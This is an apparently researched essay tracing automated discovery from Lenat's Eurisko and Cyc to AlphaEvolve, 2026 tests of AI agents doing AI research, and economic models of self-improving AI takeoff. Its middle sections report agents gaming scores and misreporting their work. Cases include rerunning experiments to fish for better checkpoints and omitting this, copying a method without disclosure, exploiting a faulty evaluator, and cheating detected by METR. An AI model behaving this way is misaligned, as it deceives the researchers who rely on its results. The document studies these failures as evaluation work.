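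The missing facts were mostly everyday ones, such as that water flows downhill. An engineer who has run out of ideas about a faulty circuit can still think of it as plumbing and look for leaks. A program that knows only about circuits has nothing to compare them with. Each such analogy could give a discovery program a new concept to define or a new rule to try.

Lenat and Feigenbaum's best figures came from DENDRAL. The atoms in the formula C₂₀H₄₃N have 42,867,912 possible arrangements. Rules about chemical bonds cut these to 14.7 million, rules for reading the mass spectrum and some further chemistry cut them to 1.07 million, and rules for reading an NMR spectrum left one. A search without these rules would have needed a computer 43 million times as powerful to keep up. Faster hardware helps little when the number of possibilities grows exponentially, as it did with AM's long definitions,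 but knowledge may slow that growth.

The example shows how much work specialised knowledge can save, but none of those rules was common sense. The last step also needed a new measurement, an NMR spectrum, before its rules could be applied. The extra concepts that made AM productive in a new field weren't common sense either, since they came from plane geometry. Dietterich argued that world knowledge was irrelevant because AM had succeeded without it. That is a fair point about AM's early success, but a program that manages without such knowledge at first might need it later.

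Lenat and Feigenbaum also ruled out a lack of computing time without testing it. AM's hit rate had fallen to less than a sixth of its early level. If each concept took about as long to explore as before, AM would have found good concepts at its old hourly rate on a computer six or seven times as fast. But if the hit rate had kept falling, AM would have needed ever faster computers to maintain that rate.

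### Forty years of Cyc

Lenat had started Cyc to supply the missing knowledge, and the 1987 paper described a three-stage plan for the work. People would first enter a large body of knowledge by hand. The program would then learn mainly by reading. Once it reached the edge of human knowledge, it would run its own research projects. The first two stages were to take about a decade each.

The team wrote down facts that books leave out because every reader already knows them. Lenat (1995) gave several examples, including that nobody eats while asleep, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table.

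The 1987 plan for Cyc allowed about 200 person-years and $50 million for the first stage. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) wrote that the project had taken 2,000 person-years over four decades and produced tens of millions of hand-written assertions. Liu, in *Cyc*, put the cost at $200 million.

Computing time was a serious problem for Cyc. Its general method for drawing conclusions was so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out, and the team quietly switched that method off about ten years before the 2023 paper. Cyc relied instead on more than 1,100 faster reasoning programs, each suited to a particular kind of problem, such as balancing chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team asked human experts how they avoided the long chain of reasoning, and often wrote another such program.

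Lenat still defended the approach in 2023, a month before he died, but he and Marcus conceded that Cyc's knowledge was often not broad or deep enough and its reasoning often too slow. They proposed pairing it with language models, for example by having a model generate statements for Cyc to check and correct.

In their account, Cyc came closest to automated discovery in a project with the Cleveland Clinic. Statistical software had linked patients' mutations to their diseases, but many of the links were spurious. Cyc tried to explain each link as a chain of causes, for example from a mutation through a protein to weakened bones. Such a chain usually predicted something else, such as a slightly raised vitamin D level, which could be checked against the patient database. Cyc was far faster at explaining a given link than at proposing causal chains unprompted, so it was better at evaluating hypotheses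 than at generating them.

Lenat and Marcus described no attempt to run a program like Eurisko on top of Cyc, so Cyc's history doesn't show whether everyday knowledge would have kept Eurisko making discoveries. It does count against the 1987 forecast that Cyc would be doing its own research long before 2023, because people were still checking every assertion by hand that year.

Outsiders had little chance to judge Cyc for themselves. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) recalls that Lenat promised him access several times but never provided it, and eventually admitted he worried that Wolfram would think Cyc was "bogus".

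### Sutton's opposite conclusion

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew nearly the opposite lesson from seventy years of AI research. He argued that building human knowledge into a program helps at first but eventually leads to a plateau, and that breakthroughs then come from general methods that can use ever more computation, above all search and learning.

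Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go programs succeeded about twenty years later by combining search with learning from games against themselves.

The rules of chess and Go determine who has won, so a program can use extra computation to play more games and learn from the results. AM had no such test for its concepts, so more computation would mostly have produced more concepts that it evaluated badly. Eurisko had such a test in Traveller, where it did well.

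Sutton objected to entering knowledge by hand because the world is too complex for people to finish the job. The overrun at Cyc fits that argument. But a program may still need a great deal of knowledge, which it would have to learn itself.

Language models support part of each argument. They learn through a general method and a vast amount of computation, as Sutton recommended. But their knowledge comes largely from human writing, and Sutton wanted systems that can discover as people do, rather than ones that contain what people have already discovered. Wolfram suspects that language models could now produce a great many of the statements Cyc's team wrote by hand.

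### The old loop with a language model inside

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) put a language model into a discovery loop much like AM's. A person supplied a scoring program and a simple first attempt. FunSearch prompted the model with some of the best programs so far to write a better one, then ran and scored the result. One of its programs built a set of 512 points in a certain eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, beating the previous record of 496.

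FunSearch could change only a single function of 10 to 20 lines, and it typically needed millions of attempts. Its successor, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, introduced, can change hundreds of lines across a whole file and needs only thousands. AlphaEvolve works as follows:

1. A person writes a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and supplies a function that scores any version.
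2. AlphaEvolve picks one program from its database to improve, and others to serve as inspiration.
3. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, along with instructions and any background material.
4. A language model proposes edits, giving the exact lines to remove and the lines to put in their place.
5. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and scores the new program, starting with easy tests and going on to harder ones only if the program does well.
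6. It stores the program with its score. Later rounds favour high scores, but the database also preserves variety so that the search does not settle on one approach too early.

Most proposals came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro added occasional better ones.

For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for an answer instead of evolving the answer itself. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. Some programs were good at large early gains, and later ones at fine adjustments. AlphaEvolve was therefore replacing its heuristics as the work changed, as Lenat had wanted Eurisko to do in mathematics.

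### What AlphaEvolve found

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices normally takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and AlphaEvolve's takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. The saving grows with matrix size because a large matrix can be divided into a 4×4 grid of blocks, and the same method can be used again to multiply the blocks. With ten levels of blocks, it needs about 19 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's. AlphaEvolve also improved the best known methods for 13 other combinations of matrix sizes.

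AlphaEvolve started from a standard numerical method and reached the improved program through 15 successive changes. For some sizes, the researchers got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting program.

Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of them and beat it in about 20 per cent. The gains ranged from noticeable to tiny. In one packing problem, the side of the outer hexagon shrank from 4.000 to 3.942, while in a problem posed by Paul Erdős, the result improved from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

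At Google, AlphaEvolve improved the scheduling of work in data centres, simplified a circuit in the company's AI chips, and sped up the training of Gemini, the model it runs on. Google DeepMind (2025) reported a 1 per cent reduction in Gemini's training time. This is recursive self-improvement, but the gain is small, and faster training does not by itself make the next Gemini better at proposing programs.

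A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of those chips. In two days it found better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a task that had taken people months. It also designed quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones and improved bounds on Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before certain patterns become unavoidable. The company chose these examples, so they show the system's range but not how often it succeeds.

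AlphaEvolve needs an automatic way to score its output, but a good score on particular cases doesn't prove a general result. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* accepts a mathematical result only if a computer can confirm the proof or an expert certifies it. According to the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences' *ScaDS.AI Colloquium*, AlphaEvolve can sometimes turn results for a few input values into a formula for all of them, and researchers have in some cases combined it with the proof system AlphaProof.

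*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, using models that anyone can download. AlphaEvolve's model has to write each edit without testing it, as the University of Virginia's *Module* on coding agents explains. NVIDIA's AVO, from March 2026, replaces that step with an agent that can test an edit, diagnose what went wrong and try again before submitting it.

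### How much computing they used

Lenat's experiments with AM ran for an hour or two each. Eurisko ran for much longer, but its total running time is uncertain. Lenat and Feigenbaum reported "several thousand cpu hours" across half a dozen fields, but Lenat had earlier reported more than 10,000 hours for chip design alone. The table compares two of Eurisko's projects with the typical limits that Novikov and colleagues gave for the newer systems.

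| Search | Candidates | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Eurisko, mathematics | about 1,000 concepts | 500 hours in total |
| Eurisko, Traveller | at least 10,000 battles | 1,300 hours in total |
| FunSearch | millions of programs | up to 20 minutes per program |
| AlphaEvolve | thousands of programs | about 100 hours per program where needed |

If AlphaEvolve spent 100 hours on each of 1,000 programs, it would use 100,000 hours of computing, 200 times as much as Eurisko's mathematics run. Many runs need far less, because some programs take only seconds to score.

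Computers can also do far more in an hour than they could in 1982. If Lenat's Xerox machine carried out a million simple operations a second and a modern AI chip carries out a hundred trillion, the chip would need about a twentieth of a second to perform as many operations as Eurisko did in its 1,300 hours on Traveller. This comparison is rough because the operations are of different kinds, and it leaves out the computation used to train the language model.

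The gap in computing power is so large that it must explain part of the difference in results. But AlphaEvolve needed about a thousandth as many attempts as FunSearch, which suggests it also made better proposals. AlphaEvolve had a stronger model, fuller prompts and more thorough scoring, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

### Changing the model or the search

Some experiments vary one ingredient at a time. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did better with each stronger language model. FunSearch had gained nothing from larger models, perhaps because the model had a short function to write and little information to work with. The results of STOP, a self-improving program, also depended heavily on the model, which is further evidence that such loops need a capable generator.

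Other experiments keep the model fixed and change the search. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) used a small Claude model to write programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among different services. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals. The best score barely rose after the first few attempts when the researchers simply prompted the model repeatedly, but it kept rising when the model could revise earlier high-scoring programs. Both methods used the same model, and so the same knowledge, which means the gain came from testing ideas and building on the results. The programs that language models wrote to rate mathematical concepts also became much better with repeated testing and rewriting.

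However, more searching does not always help. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three evolutionary methods on five tasks. All three used GPT-5 mini, and each had 40 runs of 200 proposals per task. On the three computer-systems tasks, most methods reached their best result between proposals 60 and 171, and their remaining proposals brought no further improvement.

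Starting again often worked better than continuing. In one task, the method EvoX had to pack circles into a square to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. Its runs averaged 2.614, while the best of 40 reached 2.636, level with AlphaEvolve's published result. A stalled run may therefore have settled on a poor approach that a fresh start would avoid.

The extra runs also exposed a faulty evaluator. In a task about scheduling 100 database transactions, a method called AdaEvolve produced a program that scored more than four times as high as any previous one. The program scheduled one transaction and skipped the other 99, and the scoring code didn't check for missing transactions. AdaEvolve reached its best score on this task by proposal 40, the earliest plateau in the study, and stopped improving because it had exploited this missing check.

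A task about running language models efficiently on shared hardware shows a plateau more clearly. EvoX and a second method, OpenEvolve, each made 8,000 proposals using GPT-5 mini, and both ended with a best score of 26.256. AdaEvolve reached 26.788 with the same model, scoring code and number of proposals, so 26.256 was not the limit of the task or of GPT-5 mini's knowledge.

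## How much AI research can AI systems do now?

Those evolutionary searches stalled on tasks where a program scored every attempt. A program can also score some AI research, such as making a training run faster. Choosing a question and judging what an experiment has shown are much harder to score. AI systems now do a large share of the engineering at leading AI companies and have beaten researchers on some scored problems. But in 2026 they failed two independent tests of whole research projects.

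### Work inside AI companies

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

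These figures also don't measure how much of the research Claude does, since a person may have decided what the code was for. In September Anthropic published an estimate of the share of its AI R&D work that Claude "leads". The estimate was 26 per cent for August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1 per cent for February.

The word "leads" comes from a scale in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The paper divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how automated each one is, from 0 to 5. At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, "leads", it completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. At level 5, it needs little or no human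 involvement.

Epoch AI called its ratings quite subjective. Anthropic used its own models to do the rating, so the 26 per cent figure is too high if those models tend to overrate AI work.

Research has sped up less than these shares might suggest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast. That is plausible, because if the 26 per cent were a share of working time, eliminating it without speeding up the other work would make research about 1.35 times as fast.

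Anthropic's staff gave a higher estimate. In a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

AI companies have also put some of their models' work straight into use. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote its kernels, the core code that carries out a model's calculations, and that this cut the cost of serving its models by 20 per cent. AlphaEvolve had earlier shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent.

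OpenAI also had Sol post-train a smaller model, Luna. Post-training is the stage that shapes a model's skills and behaviour after its initial training. According to The Decoder, a researcher asked Sol to find the right training settings, pick suitable chips, start the training script and check that everything ran correctly. This was substantial engineering work, but Sol was applying an existing training method.

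### Problems with a score

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

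Claude has also found new training methods, in a project on weak-to-strong supervision. There, a weak model acts as teacher and labels examples, and a stronger model learns from these imperfect labels. Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

share recovered = (S − W) / (C − W)

A weak teacher might score 60, and a strong model trained on correct answers might score 80. If the strong model scores 70 after learning from the teacher instead, the method has recovered half the gap between those scores.

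Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work and recovered 23 per cent. Anthropic then gave the problem to a team of Claude agents, each with a deliberately vague starting suggestion, such as giving some training examples more weight than others. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran experiments, and shared their findings and code. They recovered 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, the agents spent about seven times as many hours.

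Anthropic pointed out that this problem, unlike most alignment research, has an outcome that can be graded. People chose the problem and designed the scoring, and the agents did the rest of the work. Their result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in production, so it is evidence that agents can invent methods, but not that those methods are ready to use.

### Reinventing a training method

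Epoch AI tested whether agents could match a recent human invention they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

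On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and part of the gain came from repeated runs that Epoch AI did not count. Correcting for both lowered the figure to 15 per cent, and Sol seemed to have copied even that from earlier methods. Owen (2026), the full report of the same title, put Fable 5 at 2 per cent, effectively no improvement.

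Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs when they were making little progress. Scores vary at random between runs, so picking the best of many can make a useless method look good. Both agents identified this problem in their transcripts but continued anyway. Fable 5 wrote that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

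Epoch AI also tried two newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, by rebuilding part of SDPO without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several negative experiments. Neither matched the original paper, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text.

One invention is limited evidence of general research ability. The Fable 5 result is also hard to interpret. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research. Anthropic's own staff may have had a more capable version.

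### Questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues removed the score. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, before either paper was public. The questions were how to understand and control the personas that language models adopt, and how to detect when the tables of data a model receives have changed in character.

For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate GPU budget to write a paper good enough for a top conference. Researchers who had written the original paper reviewed the result. They gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the data paper 1, both clear rejections.

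The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired broken GPU servers, and people had to fix only one software bug for them. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The original authors found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

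The agents struggled when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours using small, weak experiments, then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the conclusion a "huge leap". When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

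Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. Sol found a better dataset but again ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new. It used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, before properly testing its best candidate.

Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own answers. Some members of the core team disclosed that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But bias is unlikely to explain the rejections, because the agents' own reviewing system never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision.

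A paper written by an AI system from the company Sakana passed peer review for a workshop in 2025, and the company Intology reported that a major conference on natural language processing had accepted a paper by its system, Zochi. Kirgis and colleagues consider such acceptances weak evidence, since a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Peer review is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the results suggested that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first had accepted.

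### Epoch AI's own work

In a broader test, six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. They warned that this does not mean the work is 65 per cent automated, because the models may have met the easier criteria, and a person would still have to find and fix the mistakes.

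In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. By contrast, Epoch AI had dropped the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for six recent models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

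### Which part of the discovery loop fails?

Most of these failures could come from more than one part of the discovery loop. The table lists the most likely source of each and the main alternative.

| Failure | Likeliest source | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing existing ideas | Generator proposes little that is new | Evaluator rejects unfamiliar ideas too soon |
| Relying on first attempts | Evaluator settles the matter too early | Generator has no better idea to offer |
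| Missing the key finding | Evaluator misjudges what matters | A badly designed test hides it |
| Overstating results | Agent pursues the score over the goal | Evaluator mistakes noise for progress |
| Preferring its own output | Evaluator favours familiar work | Instructions leave the standard unclear |
| Forgetting instructions | Memory loses them during long projects | Agent judges them unimportant |

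Weak idea generation cannot be the whole problem. In Epoch AI's tests, models that already knew about SDPO or were given the paper didn't need a new idea, but they still fell short. They must have had trouble implementing SDPO or judging whether it was working. Fable 5.1 abandoned SDPO after a few bad results, which suggests poor judgement, although a faulty implementation could have caused those results.

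The agents with unpublished questions began with good ideas, but David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, observed that their hypotheses became narrower and less interesting as the work went on. Kirgis's coauthors disagreed about whether this was due to a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to abandon an early view. A clearer test would be to give an agent ten ideas, one of which is known to work, and record whether it chooses that one and continues with it despite early setbacks.

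AI reviewers noticed many of the same flaws as the human experts but listed the serious ones alongside trivial ones. They also rejected both papers, but both were bad, so the rejections don't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that one widely used AI reviewer can't be trusted on its own, and that computing power was not the bottleneck.

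Overstatement is harder to classify, because Sol and Fable 5 knew that their reruns would inflate the scores and so were not simply failing to tell good results from bad. Their behavior resembles that of the Eurisko heuristic that earned a high rating by taking credit for other heuristics' work. Cheating caused a similar problem for METR (2026) when it tried to measure how long a software task Sol could complete. According to R&D World, METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, but it depended heavily on how cheating was counted.

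Yet Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by Opus 4.8, and Sol reported a negative result in their repeat experiment instead of inventing a positive one. Sol had to write a paper in that experiment, whereas in Epoch AI's test it had a number to beat, which may have encouraged the inflation. One model's behavior on two tasks is only weak evidence for this explanation.

There is some evidence that models' judgement is improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn in a session with Claude, then asked models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51 per cent of the time, and that of Mythos Preview, released about five months later, 64 per cent of the time. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, the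 rise is more informative than either figure alone. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the wider trend and adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

### Lenat's conditions applied to AI research

The conditions for automated discovery that Lenat drew from Eurisko's results give another way to ask how far these systems might get. AI research meets some of them much better than others:

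- **Little explored:** mostly not met. Submissions to AI conferences have grown exponentially, so an agent has many competitors. But new models and chips keep changing what works, which opens up areas nobody has searched.
- **A very large search space:** met. Researchers can combine data, model designs and training methods in far more ways than anyone could try.
- **Cheap to simulate:** met for small models and short programs, but often not for large ones.
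- **Many heuristics:** met, since language models have learned from a large body of advice about AI research. Some of that advice may no longer hold for newer models.
- **Ways to generate, prune and evaluate:** met when there is a reliable score. For open questions, agents can generate and prune candidates but often evaluate them badly.
- **A fitting language:** largely met. Researchers write training methods as code, which language models can edit and run.

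The cost of experiments is a serious obstacle. OpenRSI, which is building tests of AI research agents, lists three realistic model-development tasks that take between 5,815 and 20,864 hours per run on an H100, a powerful AI chip. The longest would need about seven times the GPU time that each agent had for Epoch AI's entire test. A thousand chips could finish it in about 21 hours if the work divided evenly, but a company would still pay for all 20,864 hours of chip time.

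Experiments on small models avoid most of that cost, but their results may not hold for full-size models, as Anthropic found with weak-to-strong supervision. An agent that learns only from such experiments has a problem similar to Eurisko's, whose winning designs in a war game were of little use to real navies.

An agent with many heuristics may also still be unable to improve them. Kirgis and colleagues asked Fable 5 to read the logs of their agent's failures and then revise the agent's instructions and software. Fable 5 gave too much weight to single cases and swapped rules throughout, without fixing the main problems. Eurisko also drew several rules from one failure, but it then tested them against further cases.

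The more AI progress depends on open-ended research, the more these weaknesses slow it. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from incremental work, in which researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already good at this kind of work. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the development of leading models depends on open questions like the ones they used. AI companies could help settle this by publishing where the improvements in each new model came from, and which began with a question that had no score for judging answers.

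## How do forecasts of self-improving AI treat a possible stall?

Poor judgement on open questions could stop AI systems from speeding up AI research, or only delay the speed-up. Forecasters have argued about such limits since 2008, when Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky used Eurisko as a test case in a debate. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchanges. "Foom" was their word for a very fast takeoff.

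### What each side took from Eurisko

Yudkowsky thought Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. It could rewrite its own rules, whereas people cannot redesign their own brains. Yet he wrote that it "ran out of steam", because its improvements did not lead to enough further improvements. He blamed a lack of insight, meaning the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. On this view, Eurisko's stall shows that a program needs more than access to its own rules to take off, but one with more insight still might.

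Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own explanation that programs learn slowly because they know so little. If Lenat was right, even a brilliant new design would have to acquire vast knowledge, so it would be less likely to improve much faster than everything else. Hanson added that anyone who ranked Eurisko so highly should take its builder's conclusion seriously.

Both men treated Eurisko's stall as a fact. Yudkowsky wrote that Lenat could not push the program any further, but Lenat had left to work on Cyc without reporting a limit. Eurisko is good evidence that a program can edit its own rules for years without taking off, but we can't infer much from it about how far it could have gone.

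Yudkowsky also gave an example of self-improvement that levels off. An optimising compiler is a program that makes other programs faster, and it can be run on itself. Suppose the first pass makes it 20 per cent faster, and the extra speed from each pass lets it find a further improvement one-fifth as large on the next. The total gain rises from 20 per cent to 24, then 24.8, and never passes 25. Yudkowsky called the return on each gain k. Here k is 0.2, and any constant k below 1 gives a finite total.

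In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky set out three possibilities for AI:

- **k below 1:** the easy improvements run out and progress fizzles. For example, if an effort w yields only log(w) of improvement, reinvesting the gain barely helps. With w = 1,000, the first return is 6.908 and reinvestment raises it only to 6.915.
- **k slightly above 1:** AI speeds up growth gradually, as part of a world economy in which no single system dominates.
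- **k well above 1, with fast reinvestment:** one system improves its own software, or obtains more hardware, and pulls far ahead.

The speed of reinvestment matters as much as k. In the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The reaction took two minutes to double because it depended on a small share of neutrons that emerged late. Without that delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. Yudkowsky therefore expected a self-improving AI to rewrite its code rather than wait for new chip factories.

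### A model with one main parameter

Later forecasts mostly replace k with the returns parameter, r. Let S be the capability of AI software and E the research effort accumulated so far, with both starting at 1. The simplest model has two equations:

S = E^r

dE/dt = cS

Under the first, each doubling of cumulative effort brings r doublings of capability. Under the second, AI does all the research, on fixed hardware, at a rate proportional to its capability. The constant c sets the initial pace.

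To double S, E must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the AI does that work twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
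| 0.7 | 1.35 | 14.5 years | 53.5 years |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 2.0 years | 14.5 years |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 0.94 | 6.8 months | 7.7 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |

Above r = 1, the doubling times shrink so fast that their sum is finite. With r = 1.2, capability would become infinite after about nine years. That is impossible, so r must eventually fall, and the practical question is how much capability grows before then.

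When r is below 1, growth slows but never stops, whereas the compiler's growth did stop. Even with an r of 0.7, capability would grow a thousandfold in 53.5 years. A forecaster who expects a plateau therefore needs a reason beyond a low r.

*[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, a summary of Yudkowsky's 2008 argument, says that a process applied to itself should either flatline or take off, and that progress at a human pace is extremely unlikely. The model supports this only in the long run. With r anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, the first ten doublings take between 7.7 and 14.5 years, which would look like ordinary rapid progress, so an observer at that stage could easily mistake one case for the other.

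### When computing power is the limit

The simple model assumes that faster AI researchers always get proportionally more done. But they also need chips for experiments. Let L be research labour and K the computing power available for research, both starting at 1, and suppose that

research output = 1/(0.5/L + 0.5/K)

Doubling labour raises output from 1 to 1.33. Multiplying labour by 100 raises output to 1.98, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2.

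Once output is stuck near 2, the AI no longer does the next stretch of work twice as fast, so with r = 1.2, each doubling of capability takes 1.78 times as long as the last instead of 0.89 times. An r above 1 is therefore not enough for a takeoff if the research also needs something that better software cannot supply.

The result depends heavily on how easily labour can replace computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0.5 in the formula above. The next table gives research output for other values of the elasticity, with computing power fixed and the two inputs weighted equally.

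| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |

Increasing the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.83 raises the ceiling sixteenfold. Forecasting that limited compute will stop a takeoff therefore requires a fairly precise estimate of the elasticity.

### What the data say about r

Estimating r requires a history of both capability and effort. Yudkowsky pointed to chess as a field where software had progressed quickly. Deep Blue, rated about 2,700, ran on 11.8 billion operations per second, while the later program Rybka 3 reached a rating of 3,202 on 2.4 billion. But large gains do not by themselves mean that r is high, because programmers may have put in much more work to get them.

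Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of Epoch AI estimated returns (r) directly in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). They found an r of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers keep public records of the changes they test. Estimates for some other kinds of software were above 1, with wide margins of error. Stockfish has good data but is a mature program with a narrow purpose, so its r may be a poor guide to AI research as a whole.

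In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimate how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Their central estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Progress accelerates if the number is above 1, so the central estimate favours acceleration, but the range also includes a sharp slowdown. Each doubling of efficiency would take 2.8 times as long as the last at the bottom of the range, and 0.6 times as long at the top.

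Much of the uncertainty comes from deciding what counts as research effort, since counting staff, salaries or experiments can give quite different answers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, which is 2.6 doublings. The value of r, the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of cumulative research effort, would be 2.6 if effort doubled once in that year but under 0.9 if it doubled three times.

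Past data also come from research that people ran. Yudkowsky observed that scientific progress had scaled very badly with the number of scientists, and he suspected that human institutions were largely to blame. If so, AI systems that can copy skills and share results directly might achieve a higher r than the historical one. But human researchers chose the questions and threw out bad results, so an r estimated from their work reflects judgement that AI systems may lack. These two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either well enough to say which is larger.

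### Can labour replace chips?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a company that could easily replace researchers with computing should have shifted towards computing.

The first version of the model counted all research computing equally and gave an elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power of about 2.6. The two would then be good substitutes, and fixed hardware would put no ceiling on research. The second version counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of the leading models. This gave an elasticity close to zero, so extra labour would be nearly useless without more chips.

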